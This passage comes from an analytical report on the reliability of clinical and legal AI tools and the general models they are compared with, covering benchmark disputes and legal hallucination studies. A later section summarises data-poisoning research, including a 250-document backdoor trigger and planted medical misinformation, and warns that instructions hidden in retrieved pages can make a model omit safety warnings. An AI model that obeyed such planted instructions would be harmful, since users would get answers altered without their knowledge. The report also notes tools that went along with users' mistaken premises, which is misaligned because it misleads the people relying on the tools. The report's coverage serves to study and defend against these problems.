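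The physicians may not be typical, because only 1.8% of the 12,000 OpenEvidence emailed responded. They took a median of 127 seconds per comparison to read two answers and rate them on five measures. That is enough time for a specialist to spot a familiar mistake, but leaves little to check a claim against a paper.

### Why the two studies disagree

In each study, the main questions came from users of the kind of system that performed better. The NYU study used questions that clinicians had asked GPT, and Feng and colleagues used questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence. Doctors may ask the two kinds of system different questions. Adam Rodman, for example, uses one for simple lookups and the other for tricky cases. Companies also use their customers' questions to improve their products.

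The source of the questions can't fully explain the disagreement, because the two studies also disagreed on questions from HealthBench. On those questions, the physicians in Feng and colleagues' study preferred OpenEvidence by 14.1 points on accuracy, while the AI graders in the NYU study scored it far below all three general-purpose models. OpenEvidence's 14.1-point lead was smaller than its lead on questions from its own users, which fits the idea that those questions helped it, though the estimate is imprecise.

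Using AI graders does not fully explain the HealthBench conflict either. Feng and colleagues had three general models repeat the physicians' comparisons, and these graders also tended to rate OpenEvidence best, even though GPT-5.5 strongly favored its own answers. But the graders compared whole answers side by side, while HealthBench awards points for specific items. An answer that covers more of the listed items can score higher even if a physician would find another answer more useful.

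Both studies tested Gemini 3.1 Pro. Physicians at NYU rated it well above OpenEvidence, but the physicians in Feng and colleagues' study preferred OpenEvidence. Because both groups rated the same general model, a decline in the general models is unlikely to explain the difference. OpenEvidence may have improved between February and June, or the studies' questions and graders may explain the difference.

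How researchers obtained OpenEvidence's answers could also matter. At NYU, they typed questions into its website by hand. Feng and colleagues used a direct connection to the system to avoid the formatting damage and missing text that copying from the website can cause. Such damage might explain part of the low clarity rating at NYU, but nobody has tested this. Joel Selanikio, a pediatrician whom Spichak interviewed, prefers OpenEvidence partly because of its layout.

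The studies also used their raters differently. Feng and colleagues matched physicians to questions in their own specialty, while the NYU researchers did not report doing so. Physicians at NYU scored each answer separately, so a clear, complete answer could score higher than a slightly more accurate one. Marzyeh Ghassemi told Spichak that she would expect such broad ratings to favor general models because those models write more fluently.

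### Low agreement between physicians

Physicians in both studies often disagreed about individual answers. On a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the NYU physicians' agreement on exact ratings was only 0.10 to 0.20. They agreed more often on whether an answer was acceptable, roughly 78–92% of the time. In the study by Feng and colleagues, agreement on a similar scale was 0.23 to 0.38 for four measures and 0.09 for how easy an answer was to verify.

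The average ratings still provide some information. When physicians differ in strictness or disagree about a particular answer, much of the difference cancels out over hundreds of ratings. Each of the 12 NYU physicians ranked the three general models above the two clinical tools, which would be very unlikely if they were rating at random.

Surveying more physicians would not cancel out a preference that most of them share. If they all tend to trust fluent answers, a larger survey will measure that preference more precisely without showing whether the answers are correct. A better test of accuracy would be for specialists to check individual claims against current guidelines and record which ones are wrong.

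### Competing interests

OpenEvidence asked *Nature Medicine* to retract the NYU study, alleging that the researchers had an undisclosed conflict of interest. Spichak reports the company's claim that the researchers had asked for a connection to OpenEvidence to power a competing medical AI, and that the paper appeared after the company declined. Eric Oermann, who responded for the research team, said that the team stands by its results and disclosed relevant interests as the journal and NYU required.

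OpenEvidence has a large interest in the outcome too. AusDoc's *'Irredeemable flaws'* puts the company's value at $17 billion. OpenEvidence helped plan data collection for Feng and colleagues' study, ran the survey and paid the physicians, but none of the study's authors work for the company. The statistician, Jean Feng, set the analysis plan in advance and carried it out without knowing which system was which.

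These interests are reasons to examine both designs closely, but they don't show that either set of results is wrong. Feng and colleagues made this easier by releasing their questions, answers and ratings, so other specialists can grade the same answers. The NYU researchers released sample questions and the scoring guide. Keeping the rest of the questions private prevents future models from training on them, but also prevents outsiders from repeating the test. UpToDate has criticized the sample as small and "non-reproducible", and its publisher, Wolters Kluwer (2026), argues more generally that a good benchmark score does not show that a tool is fit for clinical use.

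OpenEvidence's strongest scientific objection was that general models might have learned the public test questions in training, a problem called contamination. In *Benchmark bickering*, Kucharski describes how the company argued this on LinkedIn. The NYU researchers accept that contamination could have happened with MedQA and HealthBench, but it can't explain the results on their private questions. Bruce (2026) reports in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* that a new OpenEvidence model called Darwin scored 100% on MedQA in September. If contamination makes MedQA a poor test of general models, a perfect score on it is also weak evidence of Darwin's ability.

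### Newer comparisons

The most detailed newer comparison is by Zhao and colleagues, who tested ten systems, including the medical models OpenEvidence and Baichuan-M4, on 1,536 questions in Chinese. Physicians listed what a good answer should contain and linked each medical claim on the list to a passage in a guideline or other approved source. An answer that contained a listed safety-critical error earned no points.

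OpenEvidence's rank depended on the type of question. All ten systems answered at least 97.5% of the multiple-choice questions about guidelines correctly. On 852 short cases that stated the clinical question and supplied the necessary facts, OpenEvidence came seventh, earning 36.3% of the available points against Baichuan-M4's 65.8%. On 365 real laboratory reports, where the system had to identify the problem itself, OpenEvidence came first with 44.7%. Baichuan-M4 was second with 37.4%, and the best general model, Kimi-K3, earned 34.5%.

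One product can come both first and seventh in the same study, so two studies with different questions can easily disagree. The result also doesn't fit the simple view that clinical tools are best for lookups and general models for complicated cases. But OpenEvidence was working in Chinese, and many scoring points required citing a source, usually a Chinese guideline, even though the question didn't ask for one.

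Zhao and colleagues did not test the general models with retrieval. OpenEvidence's lead on laboratory reports may therefore come from having any documents to consult, rather than from having better ones. The researchers also used OpenEvidence through its website and submitted each question only once.

According to Hughes (2026), in *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously*, the clinical AI company Doximity announced in October 2026 that its dose-checking tool had outperformed general models, some of which made dangerous errors. This result is consistent with Feng and colleagues' study. Checking doses is a sensible use for a narrow tool, but Doximity was testing its own product, so an independent group should repeat the comparison before a hospital relies on it.

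### Good sources can still be misread

Jessica Bergsbaken and other pharmacy researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison asked OpenEvidence specific questions about drug treatment and found errors that a better document collection might not prevent. The tool gave incorrect dosing recommendations for a heart drug, including a dangerously high dose. When they asked about managing a miscarriage, it summarized research that did not apply to the question, according to the UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026).

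The paper was out by mid-June, when WHSLA's *Article of Interest* (2026) recommended it to health librarians, although the university did not announce the findings until September. WHSLA highlighted errors in how OpenEvidence summarized its sources and said earlier research had largely overlooked this problem. A few chosen questions can show that such errors happen, but not how often.

In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) examined all 4,979 references that OpenEvidence gave in response to 150 prompts. They found no confirmed cases of invented references, and most of the references were recent and from influential journals. However, they did not test whether the references supported OpenEvidence's claims.

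These studies concern different quantities in the formula from the first section. The references are real and respectable, which suggests that t, the chance that a passage is correct and current, is fairly high. The Wisconsin errors concern u, the chance that the model reads a passage correctly. Checking the passage again won't help if the model applies it to the wrong patients. The model has to take into account whom a study included, what treatment they received and whether the result answers the doctor's question.

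This also limits what the physicians' ratings can show. A plausible answer that cites a genuine paper may satisfy a physician who has two minutes to judge it. The physician might not notice that the answer misrepresents the paper until they open the citation, and the physicians in Feng and colleagues' main analysis had no citations to open.

### Why neither study isolates the documents

Vishwanath and colleagues and Feng and colleagues compared products that differ in nearly every respect, including their documents, models, search systems, instructions and ways of presenting an answer. The neurology experiment in the previous section, by contrast, kept the model the same and changed only which sites it could search.

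The general models could also search the web in both studies, so they could have found many of the same public guidelines and journal abstracts as the clinical tools. Their results don't show how web-trained models perform without approved sources. OpenEvidence and UpToDate may also rely on models that learned largely from the web. Comparing clinical products with general-purpose ones is therefore not the same as comparing verified collections with web-scale data.

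An invented example shows how misleading a product comparison can be. Suppose the collections are the verified one and the open web from the first section's example, but one company has a stronger model than the other. The stronger model answers 85% of questions correctly when it finds no useful passage and reads 97% of passages correctly. The weaker one manages 60% and 88%. The formula then gives these accuracies:

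| Model | Verified collection | Open web |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger model | 94% | 89% |
| Weaker model | 81% | 77% |

The verified collection raises accuracy by four or five points for both models. But a study that compares the stronger model on the open web with the weaker model on the verified collection will show the general product ahead, 89% to 81%. Hospital staff who read only that result might conclude that the editors' work was useless, when the weaker model caused the lower score.

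The same difficulty applies when the clinical tool does better. OpenEvidence could lead because it has better documents, because its search finds the right passage more often, or because its developers have learned what kind of answers doctors prefer. Feng and colleagues attribute its lead to substantial engineering and customization for its users, and they gave the general models only limited instructions about clinical work. Better instructions might have narrowed the gap even with the same documents.

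To separate these effects, researchers would need real results for all four cells of such a table. They could connect GPT-5.5 to OpenEvidence's collection and let OpenEvidence's model search the open web, keeping the search method, instructions and answer format the same throughout. Specialists would check the claims in every answer. The NYU researchers could not do this because neither clinical tool had a public API. Even the direct access that Feng and colleagues used returned only OpenEvidence's finished answers, so the company would also have to give researchers access to its document collection.

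## Legal research tools compared with general-purpose models

The clinical studies could not show whether a product's documents or something else caused its mistakes. Legal research offers better evidence because the AI tools tested there listed the documents they had retrieved, so researchers could often work out which step had probably failed. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which have long dominated the American market with edited collections, both advertised AI tools that would avoid false answers by relying on those collections. The tools still made many errors in a 2024 test.

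### The 2024 test of Lexis and Westlaw tools

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, put the same questions to three legal products and to GPT-4 Turbo, which had no documents to search. Lexis+ AI searched LexisNexis's cases, statutes and commentary. The other two products were from Thomson Reuters. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research searched Westlaw's cases, statutes and editors' notes, while Ask Practical Law AI searched only practical guides by the company's attorney-editors.

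The researchers registered their 202 questions publicly before the test, so they could not pick questions the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation. Another 70 depended on place or date, such as those on which federal appeals courts disagree. Thirty asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The other 22 contained a mistaken assumption, for example that a pedestrian could be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight meant for solar panels.

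The researchers graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it made a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claim, so hallucinations included real cases cited wrongly as well as invented ones. An accurate answer was correct and properly cited. An incomplete answer was either a refusal or a correct answer with no citation for its main claims. The last column of the table is calculated from the others.

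| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

GPT-4 hallucinated more often than any of the legal tools, even though Westlaw's tool appears to have run on GPT-4. Like the medical guideline studies, this result supports having models look things up, but it does not show whether an edited collection gives more accurate answers than the open web.

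Ask Practical Law AI relied entirely on material editors had written and gave the fewest accurate answers. Its guides did not cover many of the questions, which explains most of its incomplete answers. But almost half of its complete answers were wrong or wrongly cited.

Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219, and longer answers have more chances to include a mistake. If Lexis+ AI's answers had been as long as Westlaw's, with its risk per word unchanged, its hallucination rate would have been about 26%. Length might therefore account for roughly half the gap between the two tools' hallucination rates.

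The grading was more consistent than in the clinical studies. A fourth person, who had not seen the original labels, graded a sample of 48 answers and agreed with the labels on 85.4% of them. Graders can probably agree more easily on whether a case supports a sentence than on how good a medical answer is overall.

### The companies' objections

Both companies disputed the findings, according to LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026). Thomson Reuters said its own tests had shown a lower rate. LLRX quotes a legal AI blog's reply that neither company published independent results to show this.

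Thomson Reuters refused three requests for access to the Westlaw tool, so the first version of the study covered only the company's Practical Law product. It provided access after those results came out, and Magesh and colleagues added the Westlaw tool in an update.

LexisNexis said it had promised only that linked citations would be free of hallucinations, not that answers would be perfect. That promise is much weaker than it sounds, because an answer can link to a real case and still be wrong. When the researchers asked about notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, Lexis+ AI linked to a real case that another judge had decided.

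A fairer objection is that the researchers chose hard questions. They accept this and say their rates do not estimate how often the tools erred in everyday use. They wanted to test the companies' claim to have solved the problem, and an error rate of one in six is enough to refute it.

The rates are also old. The researchers tested the Lexis and Practical Law tools in March and April 2024 and Westlaw's in May. LexisNexis released a second version soon afterwards and a new assistant, Protégé, in January 2025. Thomson Reuters launched CoCounsel Legal that August. The 17% and 33% figures don't measure how these newer products perform, though the same types of error may well persist.

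### Which step failed

Magesh and colleagues compared each wrong answer with the documents the tool had retrieved and noted the likely causes. The table shows how often each cause contributed to a tool's hallucinations. Some answers had more than one cause, so the columns don't add up to 100%.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the most relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
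| The source did not apply, for example because it came from the wrong court or a later case had overruled it | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| The model made an error of reasoning or fact | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| The model went along with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Multiplying these shares by the hallucination rates gives reasoning errors in about 20% of all Westlaw answers and 5% of all Lexis+ AI answers. Westlaw's search was apparently better, but its model made more errors in using the results. The researchers had to guess at some of the causes, because they could see which documents a tool had retrieved but not which passages the model received.

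The list has no category for garbled text. The researchers did not look for it separately, but they explain 20 of the wrong answers in detail, and none involves a transcription error. Some of the documents explicitly addressed the point that the tool got wrong. For example, Ask Practical Law AI described the "undue burden" test for abortion laws as if it still applied, although the Supreme Court abandoned it in 2022. All three guides it cited discussed that change, and one mentioned the overturning of *Roe v. Wade* in its title.

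### A real case that did not support the answer

The clearest example of the problem is *Bragg v. Linden Research* (2007), a case against the company that ran the online virtual world Second Life. According to Westlaw's tool, the court recognized that participants had full intellectual property protection for digital content they created or owned in the game. The court was only describing what the company had done, writing that "Linden announced that it would recognize" this protection.

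Westlaw had the case in its collection, the search found it, and the tool cited a passage from the opinion that correctly reported Linden's announcement. But the model misread the passage and attributed the defendant's position to the court. In the formula from the first section, c, r and t were all fine, and u failed.

The tool's answer attributed a statement to the case that was not in the opinion. Westlaw's text matched the printed opinion, so proofreading or double keying would not have revealed the mistake. An editor checking whether the case was still good law would not have caught it either.

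Catching this error requires comparing the answer with the passage and checking who was speaking. A lawyer who opened the case could do that in a minute or two. A second model could do it before the user sees the answer, though it might misread the passage too. Editors could also label which parts of an opinion state the court's ruling and which describe a party's position. This human checking would be useful, but it requires legal analysis and would cost far more than proofreading.

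### Invented citations and misread ones

Invented cases are much easier to catch than misread ones because software can check whether a case exists. A publisher can restrict its tool to citing documents in its own closed collection, which should eliminate nearly all invented cases. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools from the nonprofit Free Law Project that compare AI's work with court records.

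A closed collection is not enough if the developer does not check the tool's answers against it. Surani, Gailmard and colleagues, in *What Is the Law?*, asked a Westlaw survey tool to list federal crimes, and its list included 121 provisions of the US Code that do not exist, even though the company's database contained the real code.

Software can also check quotations by searching the cited document for the quoted words, although an OCR error in the stored text could make a genuine quotation look false. This kind of search can't show whether a case supports a lawyer's argument.

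In the Sixth Circuit case *United States v. Farris* (2026), the defendant's lawyer, Steven Howe, used CoCounsel to draft a brief. The judges became suspicious partly because the file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results". All the authorities they questioned were real, but three quotations did not appear in the sources cited for them. The brief also said that in an earlier case, *Washington*, the court had reversed a longer sentence given for a leadership role, when the court had upheld it.

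A quotation check would have flagged all three quotations but not the false account of *Washington*, because that was a summary in the brief's own words. Howe worked on the AI's draft for six hours and still missed these errors. The court removed him from the case, refused to pay him for the appeal and referred him for possible discipline.

*Farris* shows that a lawyer using CoCounsel, a newer Thomson Reuters product, could still end up with misread cases. It doesn't show how often this happens or which step in CoCounsel went wrong. Other courts see similar briefs. In February, Elrod (2026), writing for the Fifth Circuit, dealt with one with quotations and assertions that the cited cases did not support.

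### What the count of court cases can show

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps the best-known public list of legal cases involving AI hallucinations. In *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, Robert (2026) describes it as a database of decisions in cases where generative AI produced fake citations or other false content. According to Vaquill AI, it listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States. Hicks writes that most of the decisions involve people representing themselves.

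The total is large enough to show that invented citations are a persistent problem for courts, but it doesn't measure how often AI tools produce them, because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI. An earlier version of the database listed 1,455 cases. The 729 added since could be 1% of about 73,000 AI-assisted filings or 0.01% of about 7.3 million. The total will also keep rising even if the tools improve, because old cases stay on the list.

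Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, cannot show whether Westlaw's tools are safer than ChatGPT. A product with more users will tend to appear in more cases, and lawyers may check a tool's output more carefully than people without legal training do. Charlotin also says that the database does not cover all fake citations or all uses of AI in court.

The list probably understates misreadings in particular. A judge's clerk will notice within minutes if a cited case doesn't exist, but has to read a real case to discover that it was misdescribed.

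### ChatGPT and specialized legal products

In the 2024 test, the general-purpose model could not search. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compared ChatGPT, with web search, to three smaller legal products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. It used 200 questions from large law firms, though the researchers later dropped one question because of an error. They collected the answers in July 2025. Lawyers from another firm answered the same questions without generative AI.

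At least two lawyers or law librarians graded each answer without knowing who or what had written it. Half the score was for accuracy, meaning whether the answer was correct. Another 40% was for authoritativeness, meaning whether it cited valid and relevant law, including the sources in the firm's model answer. The last 10% was for clear, usable writing.

ChatGPT scored 80% for accuracy, the same as the average of the three legal products, which ranged from 78% to 81%. These scores are percentages of the available points, not of correct answers, so they can't be compared with Lexis+ AI's 65% in the earlier test. ChatGPT was more accurate than the legal products on five of the ten question types and equally accurate on one.

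The legal products scored an average of six points higher on authoritativeness. Authoritativeness makes up 40% of the overall score, so this adds only 2.4 points. But it may matter more than this weighting suggests to a lawyer who has to cite the law in court. ChatGPT sometimes gave a correct answer but supported it with an article instead of a statute.

When asked for the 2025–2026 limits on campaign contributions, the legal products answered correctly, while ChatGPT suggested looking at the Federal Election Commission's website. But ChatGPT scored higher on authoritativeness for questions that needed the latest information. Vals AI points out that legal products often search only their own databases, which makes their sources more reliable but can leave them without recent material.

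The human lawyers scored 69% overall, compared with 74–78% for the AI products, partly because their shorter answers left out points the graders were looking for. The lawyers received fewer zeros, however, and did much better on a question about a "sponsor" selling through an unlicensed broker. They understood that it concerned securities, while some of the AI products treated it as a real estate question.

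None of the market leaders appeared in the study, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*, and their absence is the study's biggest weakness. Vals AI let companies withdraw before publication, and at least one major vendor took part but kept its results private, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). Companies with poor results have more reason to withdraw, so the published scores may overstate how well legal products perform as a group. At least one participant is also a Vals AI customer.

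Vals AI told every product which jurisdiction to search, and often whether to look at cases or statutes. This made the search easier than it would be for a client who doesn't know which law applies. As in medicine, the products used different models as well as different documents, so the equal accuracy scores could mean either that the legal databases didn't help or that they made up for weaker models.

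### Whether human-compiled lists are complete

Legal publishers also sell surveys, which are meant to list every law on a subject. Even if every statement in a survey has been verified, the survey can omit laws, and a reader has no way to see what is missing. Surani and colleagues used STARA, a system that searches legal codes for every provision that meets a description, to test three human-compiled lists. The first two rows of the table show the number of sections of the US Code.

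| Subject | On the human-compiled list | Additional items from STARA | STARA results judged correct, in a sample of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal crimes | 1,469 | 514 | 98% |
| Reports that Congress requires | 1,449 | 5,365 | 96% |
| San Francisco city commissions | 111 | 33 | 94% |

STARA also found at least 99.5% of the items already on each list. Some of its new finds are mistakes, but too few to change the conclusion. If 2% of its 1,983 criminal provisions were wrong and all the errors were among the new ones, about 474 of the new ones would still be real. Because the sample was only 50, the true error rate could be as high as about 11%. Even then, about 300 crimes would have been missing from the earlier list.

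These lists are not typical of a good publisher's work. The researchers who compiled the 2019 list of crimes searched for set phrases such as "shall be fined or imprisoned", so they missed crimes that Congress had worded differently. Some of the newly found provisions may also have been enacted after the list was compiled. But people reading carefully also miss things. Two San Francisco employees spent about two hours searching part of the city's code, and one found 60% of the commissions already known to be there while the other found 86%.

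STARA did far better than the commercial products on the list of crimes. Westlaw's survey tool found 7.2% of the known provisions, and at most 41.5% of its results were correct. Google's Deep Research, which searched the open web, found 14.4%, and OpenAI's version found 4.4%. About 88–89% of these two general products' results were correct, so Westlaw's edited database did not give its tool an advantage here. But the request was unusual, because Westlaw designed its tool to compare laws across jurisdictions, not to list every crime in one code.

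STARA combines the official text of the law with an open general-purpose model, Llama 3.3 70B. Before the model processes a provision, software adds the definitions and headings that apply to it, and the opening words of any sentence that continues across several numbered parts. Without these additions, a provision may be only a fragment, such as one item from a list of offenses.

Surani and colleagues measured how much this context helped while keeping the legal text and the model the same. With basic instructions, 58% of the provisions the system labeled as crimes really were crimes. Better instructions and examples raised that to 76%, and adding the context raised it to 98%. The share of provisions for which the system correctly described the offense and its penalty rose from 28% to 76%. The statutes were official and accurately copied in every version, so the entire improvement came from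 how the system presented them to the model.

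## False and planted documents

The statutes that STARA searched were genuine. Other documents are false when they are written, through honest error, fraud or an attempt to mislead, and proofreading does not catch them.

### Misinformation in a training corpus

In a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, Alber and colleagues tested how little false text it takes to harm a model. According to NYU Langone, the hospital system where the researchers work, they simulated an attack on the Pile, a popular public training set, using medical misinformation written by AI.

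In one test, 0.001% of the whole training corpus, not just of its medical text, was false. In a corpus of 100 billion tokens, that would be a million tokens, or about 750,000 words. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review that describes the study, reports that harmful responses to prompts designed to provoke them rose by 4.8%. If this is a relative increase, a model that responded harmfully 10% of the time would do so about 10.5% of the time. If it means percentage points, the rate would be 14.8%. Either way, the figure doesn't show how often a patient with an ordinary question would get a harmful answer.

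The corrupted models did as well as before on standard benchmarks, which have too few questions on any one subject to reveal such a small change. To detect planted misinformation, a developer has to test the model on the subjects that somebody might have targeted.

### A fixed number of documents

In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, 0.001% is 150 million tokens. An attacker would find it hard to get that much text into a training set, so one might expect larger corpora to be safer. A team mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025).

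Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and put 100, 250 or 500 planted documents in the training text. The documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. With 250 documents, the attack worked at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It did not work with 100. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text, about a sixth of the share in the NYU study.

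The researchers found the same pattern with a different planted behavior and when they fine-tuned existing models. So adding clean pages may not dilute planted ones as much as developers had hoped. If 250 documents were also enough in a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, they would make up about 0.000003% of it. Nobody has shown that 250 would be enough at that scale, and the largest model in the study was far smaller than today's commercial ones. Further training on clean text also slowly weakened the one planted behavior that the researchers followed up.

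For medicine and law, the more important limit is that the study tested whether planted documents could make a model produce gibberish, not whether they could make it state a false fact. The phrase that triggered the gibberish had no established meaning, so no other page in the corpus contradicted the planted ones. A false Wegovy dose would be contradicted by thousands of pages that give the right one. The finding probably applies better to subjects that few pages mention. Kandpal and colleagues counted about 10 relevant documents for some of their trivia questions, and 250 false documents on such a subject would outnumber the true ones by 25 to 1.

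Planted documents also tend to repeat the same claim, so averaging over many pages probably protects less against a coordinated campaign than against careless errors, as Krestnikov's results suggest.

### An invented disease

Researchers recently made up a disease, bixonimania, and published information about it to test whether AI systems would recognize it as fake. Chatbots began to describe it as real, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. The magazine presents this as a sign that chatbots can repeat information even when it is "painfully obvious" that it is wrong.

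Models are easily misled about an invented disease because no genuine paper says that the disease does not exist. Wu and colleagues found that models accept false documents more readily when they have low confidence in their own answers. A model has no basis for a confident answer about a made-up disease. A chatbot should detect that no textbook or health agency mentions the disease, but this requires checking sources that would cover a real disease and treating the lack of any mention as evidence that this one is invented.

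A larger test suggests that the problem is common. In a study published in the *Lancet* in January, the most reliable chatbot treated more than 10% of fabricated claims as true and the worst accepted more than half, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The researchers tested general-purpose tools, and companies have updated many of them since.

A chatbot may repeat a false claim because it learned it in training or because it found the claim on a page while searching. Researchers can tell which by asking the same model the same question with search turned off. Blocking the page helps only if the chatbot found it by searching. But a planted page can affect search-based answers as soon as a search engine lists it, while a trained model stays the same until its developer releases a new one.

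Coordinated websites make it harder for a search-based system to answer accurately. If the system gives the model five passages and three come from sites run by the same people that repeat a false claim, most of the passages support that claim.

A retrieved page can contain instructions to the model instead of false facts. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* warns that such instructions, hidden in a web page or even a clinical note, can change what the model does. For tools that search or act on a user's behalf, this is often a more pressing risk than poisoned training data, according to the paper. An instruction to leave out a safety warning would be particularly hard to notice because the rest of the answer could be true.

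### Fraud in approved journals

A system that searches only peer-reviewed journals would avoid most made-up websites. But peer reviewers usually read a manuscript without inspecting the patient records, so they can object to a weak argument or an implausible result but generally can't tell whether the patients existed.

In 1998 the *Lancet* published a paper by Andrew Wakefield and colleagues that suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism. The journal retracted it in 2010, and the *BMJ* later called it fraudulent. For twelve years, a collection whose reviewers approved every *Lancet* article would have included the paper.

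Official records have the same weakness in finance and law. Some accounts that companies file with the SEC are fraudulent, and nobody can remove frauds that haven't been discovered. Court records now contain briefs that cite cases an AI tool made up. A judge who penalizes the lawyer may name the invented cases in an opinion, so a search for one of them could lead to a genuine page on a court's website. Westlaw's misreading of *Bragg* suggests that a model could miss the judge's statement that the case does not exist.

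### When an official source changes its position

In November 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) changed one of its web pages to suggest that vaccines may cause autism (Techdirt, *Clown Show*, 2025). *Let's Talk About the CDC's Warning on Vaccine Safety* (Pezzulo, 2026) quotes the top of the page as it read in July, where the agency called the statement that vaccines do not cause autism "not an evidence-based claim" because, it said, studies had not ruled out the possibility that they do.

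Large studies have repeatedly found no link between vaccines and autism. The CDC is part of the department run by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary. Seitz and Armour (2026) reported in *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* that his own research had still produced no evidence of a link by August 2026, but that the administration was carrying out a presidential order to change childhood vaccination.

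The CDC's sentence is misleading in a way that is hard to catch automatically. Its second half is defensible if taken literally, because no set of studies can rule out every possible effect. A program that looks for false statements might not flag it, but a parent who read it would probably conclude that scientists seriously suspect a link.

The page was still on cdc.gov, which almost any list of approved medical sources would include. A hospital that approved the site in 2024 would have received the new text automatically.

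### A chatbot limited to official sources

On 29 September 2026 the White House launched America.gov, a chatbot advertised as giving "simple answers only from official government sources". *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026) cites the site's lead developer as saying it was built with help from Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok. America.gov is therefore a public example of the mixed approach, which limits a web-trained model to approved sources.

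Céline Gounder, a physician and CBS News correspondent, asked the America.gov chatbot 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other health topics. *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* reports both right and wrong answers and points out that the chatbot's health answers cite agencies that Kennedy runs. A wrong answer counts against those sources only if the chatbot accurately repeated what an agency had written, rather than misreading a correct page.

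Paul Offit, a professor of pediatrics, thinks that America.gov gives false and biased information about vaccines. Defend Public Health's *Whopper of the Week* (2026) reports his opinion but gives no test results to support it, and the group campaigns against Kennedy's policies. The changed CDC page is better evidence that an official source can become misleading, because anyone can compare the old and new text.

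On other subjects, the chatbot's answers undercut many of Donald Trump's statements on the day of the launch, according to ABC News' *Trump touts America.gov, but government-sourced AI answers undercut many statements* (2026). Official sources do not simply follow the president, because a government publishes an enormous number of documents over many years and a new administration can't easily rewrite them all.

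The people who run a chatbot can change its answers without changing the documents it uses. *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the America.gov chatbot at first contradicted Trump's claim to have won the 2020 election, then stopped answering some political questions, though it still debunked other claims of his. *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) found that some users got answers about the election while others got refusals. Legum calls this censorship, but The Straits Times treats political interference as speculation. The change came within about a day, so new instructions to the chatbot seem a more likely cause than edits to agencies' pages.

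### What each defense catches

Developers can have experts read documents before adding them, limit the search to approved sources, check claims automatically against a database, or compare each answer with the passage it cites. The table shows how these defenses apply to four of the problems above. Its entries are judgments based on how each defense works, not measured results.

| Defense | Invented disease | Fraudulent trial in a good journal | Misleading change to an official page | Sound page that the model misreads |
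|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts read each document | Usually catches it | Usually misses it | Catches it if they read the new version | Misses it |
| List of approved sources | Catches it if the list leaves out unreviewed papers | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Automated fact check | Often catches it | Misses it if the database relies on the trial | May catch it | May catch it |
| Comparison with the cited passage | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Usually catches it |

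Expert reading works only for small collections. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* calls comprehensive expert screening of training data impractical and prohibitively expensive. Checking a sample doesn't solve the problem. Souly and colleagues trained their largest models on 260 billion tokens, which included 250 planted documents. If each document had 1,000 tokens, there would be 260 million documents, and an auditor would have to read about 3.1 million at random to have a 95% chance of seeing even one planted document. At a minute each, this would take 26 working years, and the auditor would still have to recognize the planted document.

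A random audit can show that errors are rare, but 250 planted documents may do harm even if they are a small share of the collection. In a collection the size of Butler and Butler's law book (4,876 passages), however, 250 planted passages would be about 5% of the total, and a random sample of 60 would have a 95% chance of including at least one.

A list of approved sources is much cheaper and should block most anonymous or coordinated websites. But it doesn't change what a model learned in training, and it increases the damage when an approved source publishes something misleading, because every product that relies on the CDC receives the same misleading page on the same day.

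Alber and colleagues built an automated fact check using a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of relationships such as which drug treats which disease. It screened what the models wrote, so it could catch misinformation learned in training, which neither a list of sources nor a proofreader can do. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that the check caught 91.9% of the harmful content. Its F1 score, which combines that figure with the share of flagged passages that were harmful, was 85.7%, which implies that about 80% of the flags were correct.

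In everyday use, far fewer flags would be correct, because most answers are harmless. If half of the passages in the test were harmful, the check must have wrongly flagged about 23% of the harmless ones. If 1% of 10,000 everyday answers were harmful, a check with the same error rates would catch 92 of the 100 harmful answers and wrongly flag about 2,200 harmless ones. A person would have to review about 25 flagged answers to find each harmful one. A hospital might accept that much review for answers about drug doses, but not for every question.

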